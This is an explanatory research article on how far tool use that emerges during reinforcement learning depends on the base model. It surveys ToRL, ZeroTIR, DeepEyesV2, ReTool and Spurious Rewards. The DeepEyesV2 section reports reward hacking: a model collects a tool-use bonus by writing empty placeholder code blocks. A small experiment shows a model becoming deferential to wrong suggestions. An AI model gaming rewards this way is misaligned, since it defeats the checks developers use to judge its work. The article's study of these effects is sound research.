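# How Far Emergent Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning Depends on the Base Model

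## What are a base model, mid-training and emergent tool use?

Emergent tool use is when a language model starts using tools during reinforcement learning, such as by writing and running code or querying a search engine, even though that training contains no examples of it. In the reinforcement learning discussed here, the model produces answers, a program scores them only on whether the final answer is correct, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour the model learns from the reward and how much it had already learned from earlier training text.

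In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of any code in the response. Whenever a model wrote a block of Python, an interpreter ran it and inserted the output into the text, and the model continued writing. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. The initial 40% needs explaining as well as the increase, because at the start of training the reward had had almost no time to affect how often the model wrote code.

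### The stages of training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. Mid-training continues with the same objective on a smaller, selected mixture of data, often rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions. Everything after that is post-training, which can include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses; preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses; and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a model on example tool-use transcripts before reinforcement learning is called a cold start.

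A base model is a model after pretraining and any mid-training, but before any post-training. Li and colleagues use the term this way, and they gave their models no cold start.

"Mid-training" is a recent term, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *OctoThinker* that it has no agreed definition. They define it as a stage that requires an amount of computation and data between that of pretraining and post-training. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data usually includes some general pretraining text alongside the specialised material. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list longer context windows, which let a model handle longer documents, as a typical aim of mid-training, but other developers extend the context window in a separate stage.

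One of those developers is the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its Olmo 3 models with their full training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 to 100 billion for long context. Mid-training is under 2% of the total, but its contents matter a good deal here. For each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, the developers generated 100 similar problems and then wrote solutions to them in Python. They also added instruction-and-response data and long "thinking traces", which are step-by-step reasoning that stronger models had produced. So a base model in the current sense can have been trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems with programs as answers before reinforcement learning begins. Outsiders cannot check this for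 most models, because the developers do not publish the data.

### How a reward for answers reaches the code

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, introduced the name. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers. RLVR replaces it with a verification function, a program that gives a fixed reward if it can verify that the answer is correct and no reward otherwise.

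To turn rewards into changes in the model, most of the experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of complete responses, or rollouts. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its neighbours:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

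Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rewards of 1 and −1, as in ToRL, give the same advantages because the division cancels the difference in scale. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, no rollout differs from the mean and the question has no effect on the model. If exactly one is right, it gets about +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

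GRPO then applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so a reward that ignores code can still change how often the model writes code. When a rollout that uses a Python program gets the right answer, the update raises the probability of every token in the response, including those that opened the program, whether or not the program helped. GRPO compares rollouts for the same question, so code gets no direct credit merely because the model tends to use it on easy questions. It gets direct credit only if rollouts with code are right more often than rollouts in prose on the same question.

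### Code that runs and code that does not

Much of the evidence about "tool use" concerns models that had no tool. In tool-integrated reasoning, by contrast, something outside the model executes its code or query and returns the result. Li and colleagues represent such a response as a repeating sequence: natural-language reasoning, code, the output of that code, then more reasoning that can draw on the output. The model writes the reasoning and the code, and an interpreter produces the output. Li and colleagues excluded the output tokens from the training loss to keep the model from memorising them.

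Code reasoning looks almost the same as tool use on the page. The model writes a program as part of its solution, writes the output it predicts, and continues. But the program never runs, so if the model makes an arithmetic mistake, the predicted output is wrong.

A base model can have a habit of opening a code block when given a mathematics problem, whether or not it has an interpreter to run the code. With an interpreter, a correct program yields a correct number, but without one, writing a program helps only as far as it helps the model reason, and may well work less well than prose. A finding about how often a model writes code therefore carries over between the two settings more easily than a finding about how much the code improves its answers.

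### Two senses of "emergent"

In the weak sense, a behaviour is emergent if nobody demonstrated it during the training stage in question. Li and colleagues use this sense when they write that tool use emerges "without explicit instruction, solely through reward-driven learning". They used no example transcripts, but their prompt did ask the model to combine natural-language reasoning with programs. Qwen2.5-Math's starting figure of 40% was measured with that prompt, and a different prompt could have given a different figure.

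In the strong sense, a behaviour is emergent only if the base model lacked it. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) use this sense in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* when they cite findings that self-reflection and backtracking do not emerge during RLVR, because the base model already has them. Code writing in ToRL is emergent only in the weak sense. Much of the argument in this field comes from people using "emergent" for both senses.

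A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so strictly speaking no behaviour is ever absent. In the strong sense, "absent" therefore has to mean "rarer than some threshold", and we can use the arithmetic of training to set one that is not arbitrary.

### The selection rule

Take a model that can answer in only two ways, with code or in prose. It uses code with probability p. This is its prior for code, if p is measured before reinforcement learning starts. Code answers are right with probability a, prose answers with probability b, and a right answer earns 1. The expected reward is

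J = pa + (1 − p)b

Training does not adjust p directly. A model's last layer produces unbounded scores, called logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. With two options, what counts is the difference between their logits, which equals the log-odds of code, z = log(p / (1 − p)). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and a small change in p changes J by (a − b) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the expected reward in the log-odds:

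dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(a − b)

The sign of the slope depends only on a − b, so code spreads if it succeeds more often than prose and shrinks if it succeeds less often. The speed also depends on the prior p. In an invented example with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, at p = 0.4 the slope is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, and at p = 0.001 it is about 0.0002. Code has the same advantage over prose in both cases, but the slope is 240 times smaller in the second. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly doubles both slopes and barely changes their ratio.

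The rule is the two-behaviour case of a known result. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a model that mixes several behaviours and finds that the gradient on each behaviour's logit is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same p(1 − p) factor from a more general result. The change in any fixed trait of a model's outputs equals the covariance between the trait and the reweighting of responses, where reweighting is a response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. This is the Price equation of evolutionary biology. For a yes-or-no trait such as "contains code", the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reweighting between responses with code and responses without it. If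 no response shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait's frequency cannot change, whatever the reward.

Soubki and colleagues also checked the equation on a real model, a small Qwen model that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included someone's suggested answer, and they rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following nearly every wrong suggestion in the test, and the covariance closely tracked the change. The model became more deferential because deferring coincided with right answers.

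A low prior makes training take longer. If training follows the slope smoothly, with the same invented numbers and a step size of one, going from p = 0.4 to p = 0.8 takes about 41 units of time, and going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.8 takes about 5,100. That factor of 125 depends heavily on the optimiser. Under a natural gradient, which rescales each step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, the same two increases take about 9 and 41 units. The optimisers that train language models match neither idealisation, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

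Chen and colleagues studied a version with many reasoning patterns, each with a fixed success rate. With little or no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy puts all its probability on the most successful pattern, whatever the prior was. Training converges on this policy quickly if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern but the best. If the second-best pattern is too successful for that condition to hold, their bound on the waiting time can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern gets rarer relative to the rest. On this account, the reward determines the policy that unlimited training would reach, but whether a run of realistic length reaches it depends largely on the base model. They recommend supervised fine-tuning first, to make the best pattern common enough to avoid slow convergence, which is also the rationale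 for a cold start.

### When a behaviour is too rare to reward

The slope is an average over all the responses the model might give, but a real run uses only the ones it samples. Li and colleagues used 128 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, as did Wang and colleagues. That makes 2,048 responses per step, of which about 2,048p contain code.

| Prior p | Slope (a = 0.6, b = 0.4, invented) | Code answers per step |
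|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.048 | about 819 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | about 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.000002 | about 1 in 49 steps |

In a run of 100 steps, the model writes about 205,000 responses. A behaviour with a prior of one in a million has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing even once, and it must also lead to a right answer before the reward can reinforce it. One in a million is therefore a sensible threshold for calling a behaviour "absent" in a run of that size. The threshold depends on the budget, since ten times as many rollouts can find a behaviour ten times as rare.

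A rare behaviour is seldom sampled, but each sample can produce a large update. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the logit of a sampled action with probability p rises by the learning rate times the advantage times (1 − p). *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula for the tokens of a language model. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the update is nearly the largest possible for a given advantage. The advantage may be large too. If a single code answer solves a question on which the other 15 rollouts fail, its advantage is the +3.87 computed earlier.

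Luck therefore plays a part near the threshold. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the alignment research group Geodesic, simulates a model with three possible actions, two of them equally good. Runs that started identically, with the two good actions equally likely, ended with very different action probabilities depending on which good action the model happened to sample in the first few steps. So a single training run in which a rare behaviour became common, or failed to, is weak evidence about the base model.

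*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that when the correct responses to a problem start out with low probability, RLVR tends to make them even less likely, because the model keeps sampling its most probable answers and the updates strengthen those answers whether they are right or wrong.

### What the rule leaves out

Treating "answers in code" as one behaviour assumes that rewarding one program makes other programs more likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) gives some support for this. It measured how much an update on one correct solution raises the probability of another. Solutions that used the same mathematical method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on one another. However, the paper compared mathematical methods, not code with prose.

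Real models also have more than two options. In Geodesic's simulations, a good action that starts out likely can suppress a better one that starts out rare, and the better one becomes dominant only after much more training. Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about learning rate and response length, that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per question. In their experiments, this narrowing came before a sudden collapse in accuracy. A rise in code use can therefore be part of a general narrowing, in which some strategy would have come to dominate anyway and code did because it was more likely at the start.

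The derivation also leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. When the reward is purely random, a equals b and the rule predicts no drift, so any systematic change must come from something the rule doesn't include.

The most serious omission may be that a and b, the success rates with and without code, stay fixed. Chen and colleagues found that the success rate of a given pattern often stayed about the same through RLVR, most clearly in a number puzzle, while the model's choice among patterns shifted a lot. In ToRL, however, the share of executed programs that ran without errors kept rising, so the model was getting better at code as well as using it more. Such improvement can affect the direction of training as well as its speed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 but could reach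 a = 0.6 with practice. At p = 0.4 the slope is −0.024, so training pushes the model away from code before it gets that practice. Two base models that start out equally likely to use code can therefore move in opposite directions if only one has learned from its earlier data to write programs that work.

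## Which models produced the first reports of tool use emerging from reward?

The first reports all used models from one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues trained the family's mathematics models in March 2025, and *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reported a similar result for its general-purpose models in May. The other early projects described below also started from Qwen2.5 models, including two in which reward alone achieved little. Because all these projects used the same family, the choice of family can't explain why some runs worked and others didn't, and the results can't show whether other families would behave the same way.

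### ToRL and the mathematics models

Li and colleagues collected 75,149 competition problems with checkable answers and kept 28,740 of balanced difficulty. The prompt included the instruction "Please integrate natural language reasoning with programs to solve the problem above".

The model called the interpreter through ordinary text rather than a special command. It wrote a Python block, closed it and opened a second block labeled "output", as models also do when they are about to guess a program's result. That label triggered the interpreter, which returned the program's result or, if the program crashed, the last line of the error message. Neither the prompt nor the reward mentioned the label. A model that never wrote it would not have received any results, so the scheme relied on Qwen2.5-Math already following code with an output block at least some of the time.

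By default, the software ran only the first program in each response. The rise from 40% to 80% is in the share of responses that contain code, whether or not the code ran. Since 40% of responses contained code at the start, the model never had to discover programming by luck.

During training, the model also put a growing share of its code before its final answer. Code that came after the answer served as a check on it and could not affect the reward.

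The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME24, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Reinforcement learning without an interpreter scored about 14 points lower, and Alibaba's own post-trained version of the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 26.7% with an interpreter. The examination has 30 problems and each model answered them once, so 43.3% is 13 correct answers and the 14-point lead is about four problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, the model led Alibaba's version by less, 82.2% to 78.8%. The paper reports a five-benchmark average of 62.1% for the 7B model, but the five individual scores average 56.1%.

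Li and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when a program failed to run, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the penalty encouraged very simple programs, which rarely crash but don't solve hard problems.

### What Alibaba disclosed about the training data

The initial 40% probably came from both the base model's earlier training data and the prompt, though it may have come from only one of them. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main public account of that data.

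The developers started from the general Qwen2.5 base models and continued next-token training on a mathematical corpus of over 1 trillion tokens. They call this pretraining, but it serves the same purpose as mid-training and is about ten times as large as the mid-training stage of Olmo 3. An earlier version of the corpus had 700 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, code snippets, encyclopedias, exam questions and synthetic problems with answers. The developers expanded it with more text from web documents, books and code repositories, and with more synthetic mathematics generated with an older model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct.

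Qwen2.5-Math could therefore have learned to program in at least two stages of training, first as the general model and then on the mathematical corpus. Yang and colleagues report that the general model generates code better than its predecessor.

Tool transcripts are different from programs in a corpus, and the report documents them only for the later Instruct models. To produce the transcripts, the developers had their current best model attempt 190,000 existing problems with a Python interpreter. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, retrained the model on them and repeated the process. The resulting model then produced solutions to another 205,000 synthetic problems. Li and colleagues did not train the Instruct models, so none of this data reached ToRL by a documented route. The synthetic part of the base corpus is not an obvious route either, because the older model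 that wrote it was post-trained on step-by-step reasoning in English, without tool transcripts.

That is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Alibaba had already trained the base model to use an interpreter. It isn't conclusive. The report does not give:

- the share of code, or of synthetic text, in the corpus
- how often a program in the corpus has its output printed after it
- whether the material from the web and from code repositories included other people's tool transcripts
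- how the base models perform with an interpreter, since the developers tested them only with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

The second gap is directly relevant to ToRL's trigger. Code repositories often contain computational notebooks, which store each block of code with its output underneath. Training on many notebooks could teach a model to write an output block after a program, even if the corpus contained no transcript of a language model using a tool.

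ToRL's prompt contains a sentence that Yang and colleagues had already used, word for word, to test their Instruct models with an interpreter. Their template puts the question first and then asks the model to solve "the problem above". ToRL's template, as printed, puts the question after the sentence, so "above" refers to nothing, and it seems likely that Li and colleagues copied the wording. The templates can't be compared much further, because the report's account of its tool data doesn't describe the markers around code and output. The shared sentence means that ToRL began with a request that Alibaba had already found suitable for getting programs out of closely related models, though it doesn't show that the base model had seen the sentence before.

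### ZeroTIR and the general models

*Agent RL Scaling Law* calls its method ZeroTIR, for tool-integrated reasoning with no supervised examples. It starts from the general Qwen2.5 base models, which were not trained on the extra trillion tokens of mathematics. This removes that extra training as a possible explanation of ToRL's result.

Its tool also requires less of the model. The model marks its Python code with the ordinary code markers of Markdown, the formatting language of most programming documentation, and doesn't have to announce an output. When the model closes a code block, the software runs the program and inserts the result. The model then continues writing, and the loop repeats until it gives a boxed answer, ends its response or reaches the limit on programs.

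After training, ZeroTIR's 7B model used code in 89% of its responses, against 83% for ToRL's 7B model in the same comparison. It averaged 52.3% on AIME24, AIME25 and MATH500, and ToRL's averaged 51.8%. The half-point difference means little, because the two projects used different problems and algorithms, and ZeroTIR allowed up to 20 programs per response where ToRL allowed one. But a general Qwen2.5 model can reach about the same code use and scores, so the mathematical corpus is unnecessary for this behaviour, at least at 7B.

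In the runs with a tool, code use first fell and then climbed well above its starting level. Since it had room to fall, the general base model must also have been writing code before training with the reward began. The paper attributes the fall to early difficulties in generating code. This fits the selection rule if programs failed more often than prose at first and succeeded more often later.

ZeroTIR discards questions on which the model's accuracy is below 20% or above 80%. With 16 responses per question, a question with three or fewer right answers therefore has no effect on the model. This removes the large updates that a rare behaviour can produce when it yields the only right answer in a group. As a result, it matters more that the model already shows the behaviour often before training.

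The results by size are averages over seven sets of competition problems. The last column is the "code ratio", a term the paper doesn't define. It is presumably the number of programs per response, since it often exceeds 1.

| Model size | Trained without a tool | Trained with a tool | Code ratio with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.6% | 17.2% | 4.1 |
| 7B | 18.9% | 31.0% | 3.5 |
| 32B | 35.9% | 34.2% to 39.3% | 1.6 to 2.0 |

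The tool helped the 7B model most. The benefit at 32B is hard to discern, partly because the runs with a tool also used a different algorithm and different problems.

The 1.5B runs also show that the behaviour can be fragile, even with the same base model and reward. When allowed 20 or four programs per response, the model learned to use the tool and wrote code frequently. When allowed only two, it ended up writing almost no code (a code ratio of 0.07) and averaged 10.3%, no better than without a tool. The difference may be due to the allowance or to luck in the early steps, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell which.

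The result from the general model shows that a model need not be specialised for mathematics to learn tool use from reward. Earlier training may still have contributed a lot, because the general model was itself pretrained on code. The two cases also aren't independent. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math by continuing to train the general Qwen2.5 models, so ToRL also started with whatever those models had learned about programs. *Agent RL Scaling Law* describes its aim as learning tool use without instruction or pretraining on tool-use examples. The researchers supplied no such examples, but they did not control what Alibaba had put into the base model. The paper also doesn't print its prompt, so it is hard to judge how spontaneous the "spontaneous code execution" of its title was.

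### When reward alone did not work

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that answers questions about images by writing Python, for example to crop a picture or calculate from a chart. They first ran a pilot that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL, the version of Qwen2.5 that takes images as well as text.

At first the model occasionally tried to write Python, but the programs were often faulty or wouldn't run. Later in training, it stopped writing code and produced brief reasoning followed by an answer. When the researchers added a bonus for using the tool, the model started to write programs that ran, which suggests that it had the basic ability. With more training, it converged on exactly one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. This was reward hacking, because the model had learned to collect the bonus without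 doing any computation.

Other measurements by Hong and colleagues suggest why. With the tool and no extra training, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.9% on V*, a test of finding small details in images, and 36.2% on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. Without the tool, it scored 78.5% and 45.6%. Since using the tool lowered the model's scores, the selection rule predicts the decline in the pilot. ZeroTIR's models recovered from a similar decline, but Qwen2.5-VL did not, perhaps because its programs were rarer or worse, or because short programs are less likely to help with image questions.

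The choice of tool also seems to matter. DeepEyes, an earlier model whose training set-up the pilot followed, learned to crop images through reinforcement learning alone. Choosing a region to crop is much easier than writing a working program.

Hong and colleagues then tried a cold start. They had stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, solve problems with tools, and trained their model only on the transcripts with a right answer and error-free code. After this supervised training, reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and format worked without the bonus. The model used tools on most questions straight after the cold start but less often by the end of reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on MathVerse rose from 47.1% to 52.7%. It learned to use tools from the examples and became more selective through the reward.

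A different kind of difficulty appears in work by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*. They assembled 144 reasoning and planning tasks, such as puzzles, logic problems and stacking blocks in a given order, and used 107 for training and 37 for testing. Their models were Qwen2.5 Instruct models, so these had already been through post-training. The main recipe was supervised training on 6,500 transcripts from GPT-4o, followed by GRPO. These are the accuracies on the 37 test tasks:

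| Model size | Interpreter, no training | After supervised training | After GRPO as well | With questions in a chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 20.1% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 58.0% |
| 7B | 38.1% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| 14B | 44.4% | 60.1% | 63.6% | 72.4% |

The examples account for most of the improvement. Standard GRPO added about another 3.5 points, but this gain came after supervised training, so it doesn't show the effect of reward alone. When the researchers trained the 14B model with reward alone, it barely improved, even with the question ordering that worked best in the main experiment.

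They attribute the small gains to the variety of tasks. Many tasks were so hard that the model rarely or never got them right, which gave GRPO little signal to learn from. With 50 examples per task, training on one task raised accuracy by up to 27.4 points, while training on 107 tasks raised it by only 3.3. Starting with questions the model answered correctly about half the time recovered much of the lost improvement, as the last column shows.

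The selection rule suggests a possible second reason. On the 107 training tasks, the untrained 14B model scored 35.9% with access to an interpreter and 40.8% when it reasoned only in prose. The 3B and 7B models also did slightly worse with the interpreter. These scores don't cleanly measure the success rates of code and prose, because averages can hide tasks on which code helped, and a model with an interpreter can still choose prose. But they give little reason to expect that rewarding right answers would have pushed these models towards code.

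Chen, Liu and colleagues also compared starting models directly. They replaced Qwen2.5-7B with a model of the same size that had been trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a model known for reasoning in prose. Before any further training, the replacement scored 28.7% when asked to answer in code, while Qwen2.5 scored 41.5%. The same supervised training narrowed the gap but didn't close it, raising the scores to 53.1% and 57.0%.

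Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, report the most striking gain from reward, but they too gave the model examples first. They took written solutions to mathematics problems, substituted code and its output for the calculations that a computer could do, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result. This cold start raised accuracy on AIME24 from 26.7% to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.0%. A comparison model with a text-only cold start and no interpreter reached 40.0% after more than twice as many training steps. During reinforcement learning, the share of responses with code rose to nearly 98%, and the programs grew to almost five times their earlier length.

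ReTool shows that reward can add a lot, 26 points in this case, once a model knows the format. It reports no run with an interpreter and without the cold start, so it can't show that a cold start is necessary, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

The format used to mark code may matter more than it seems. ReTool uses special tags, which the model learned from the examples. ToRL and ZeroTIR had no examples to teach new tags and relied on the code markers that models already write. In early tests, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that these natural markers worked better than tags they imposed, which they attributed to the markers being closer to what the model had learned in pretraining. Connecting an interpreter to markers the model already writes uses some of the base model's knowledge before the first reward.

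The failures still don't show that the base model was the cause, because the tasks also differed. ToRL and ZeroTIR used competition mathematics, where a short program can often compute the answer directly. The two failures involved images or a wide mixture of puzzles, and also started from different Qwen2.5 models.

### Did the behaviour come "solely" from reward?

Li and colleagues make this claim about calling the tool strategically, cutting down on ineffective code, and switching between calculation and analysis. The claim is too strong for the first step, writing a program at all, given the prompt, the starting rate, and a trigger that relied on how the model already wrote code.

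The evidence for the subtler abilities is limited. The paper shows one response in which the model repairs a program after an error message, and another in which it checks a prose answer with code and corrects it. Both come from late in training. Without a count of how often the untrained model did these things, we can't tell whether the abilities were new.

Two later projects have somewhat better candidates for emergent behaviour, because the researchers knew what was in their cold-start fine-tuning data. Hong and colleagues saw their model open web pages from inside its Python programs, which none of their fine-tuning examples did. Feng and colleagues saw theirs correct faulty code without having trained it on corrections. Either model could still have learned the behaviour in pretraining, and programs that fetch web pages are common in public code.

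There is much stronger evidence that reward affects how often a model uses a tool. ZeroTIR reports two runs with the same 7B base model, algorithm and problems. The model trained without an interpreter had a code ratio of 0.14 when it was later given one, compared with 3.5 for the model trained with an interpreter. The second model was allowed more programs in the test, 20 against four, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Rewarding correct answers made code far more common when the model could run programs during training than when it answered in prose.

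Even this pair doesn't show that the reward had to track correctness. ToRL's comparison run doesn't show it either, because it removed the interpreter and so measures how much the tool adds to accuracy, not how much the reward adds to the use of code. This gap is serious for a model like Qwen2.5-Math, which often writes code without being asked, because any training that amplifies existing habits might make it write more. None of these five projects ran the experiment that would test this, which is to keep the model, prompt and interpreter the same and replace the reward with one that ignores whether the answer is right.

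## What does Qwen2.5-Math do with code before and after training on spurious rewards?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran most of the missing experiment in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math with a reward for correct answers, then with rewards that carried less and less information about correctness, down to a coin flip. A reward is spurious if it has little, no or negative correlation with correctness. Under the spurious rewards, the model wrote more code and its test scores rose. The model still had no interpreter to run its code, so all of that code is code reasoning.

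### Five rewards

The researchers used GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems called DeepScaleR, with 64 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, half as many rollouts as in ToRL. They kept Qwen2.5-Math's default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box. It doesn't mention programs. All five rewards are either 1 or 0:

- **Correct answer:** the response gets 1 if its answer is right.
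- **Majority vote:** before training, the model answers each question 64 times. Its most common answer becomes the label, right or wrong, and matching responses get 1.
- **Format:** any response with something in the box gets 1.
- **Random:** each response gets 1 with a probability of one half, whatever it contains.
- **Incorrect answer:** the researchers keep only the questions on which the majority vote was wrong, and responses that match the wrong label get 1.

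Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500. These are the improvements in percentage points:

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

Random rewards eventually produced about three quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. Format rewards worked quickly, but their gains then shrank, while random rewards worked slowly, so which looks better depends on when training stops. Co-author Nathan Lambert's early account in Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reported gains of 19.8 points for format rewards and 15.8 for random rewards, close to the 150-step figures.

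The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved under all five rewards. With random rewards, it took more than 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are easier than AIME's.

The incorrect reward is more informative than its name suggests. Each wrong label is the answer the model gave most often, so a response probably has to follow a fairly typical line of reasoning to match it. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer. They also note that a response must state an answer the checking program can read to match, which makes this partly a format reward. According to the project's slides, also titled *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a few of the "incorrect" labels were variants of correct answers because of a fault in extracting answers.

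As Interconnects notes, only the random reward is independent of what the model writes. It can't work by happening to reward mostly right answers, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so when most of the rewarded responses are right, most of the penalised ones are too. Random selection also can't explain the drift towards code. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, which they think favours responses that are already likely.

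The improvement also depended on the test. On AIME24, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME25, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards clearly did better than the other four, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement on older tests to memorized answers.

### The same rewards on other models

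Shao and colleagues trained eight more models with the same five rewards: the general Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, four Llama models from Meta, and two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute. One OLMo2 model is a base model, and the other (OLMo2-7B-SFT) has had supervised fine-tuning.

Both general Qwen2.5 models clearly improved under every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct benefited from rewards based on correct answers and majority votes, but not from spurious rewards.

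Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran a similar comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Their results on MATH-500 show the same divide:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B (40.8% before) | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct (32.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Random | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Incorrect answer | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Format | +14.5 | −1.0 |

Even random rewards helped the general Qwen model substantially in these runs, but Wu and colleagues doubt that the model family is the reason. Llama scored 60.4% on Operation, one category of reasoning puzzles, before this training and gained 8.8 points from random rewards. They found no sign that either model had memorised those puzzles. They argue that spurious rewards work where a model is already good at the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, also mentions improvements on non-Qwen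 models and treats the cause as an open question.

Previous reinforcement learning also makes a difference. Alibaba's post-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct barely improved with any reward Shao and colleagues tried, including one for correct answers. They suspect that its earlier training had already produced the available gains.

### What code reasoning looks like

One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the distance formula, wrote that it would compute the result in Python, and produced a short program ending in a print command. Then it wrote "output: 10.816653826391969". No interpreter had run the program, but the number is correct to 14 decimal places. The response then simplified √117 in prose to √(9 × 13) and finally to 3√13, the right answer.

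The program contributed little to that answer. The answer had to be a radical, and the model derived it without the program. So the presence of code can indicate a good response even when the code is not what makes it good.

The model's guesses are sometimes wrong. Asked to write 999 in base six, it wrote a suitable program but guessed 4323 instead of 4343. When the researchers changed the number to 1000, it used almost the same program and correctly guessed 4344. They then reworded the original question, asking how to represent 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, and the model wrote no code and reached 4343 in prose.

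The mathematics was the same in both wordings, so whether the model uses code seems to depend on how closely a question resembles its training data. Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model saw many code-assisted solutions in pretraining. Lambert goes further and suggests that Alibaba may have used synthetic data made with tools, including questions like those in the test but with different numbers. This is a guess, because Alibaba's report documents tool transcripts only for the Instruct models, but the accurate 14-decimal output makes it reasonable.

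### How often the models wrote code before training

Shao and colleagues counted a response as code if it contained the word "python", which models normally write at the top of a Python block. They compared the accuracy of MATH-500 responses with and without code. The last column shows the selection rule, p(1 − p)(a − b), computed from their figures.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Slope |
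|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −0.016 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −0.004 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct wrote no code at all, so their slope is zero.

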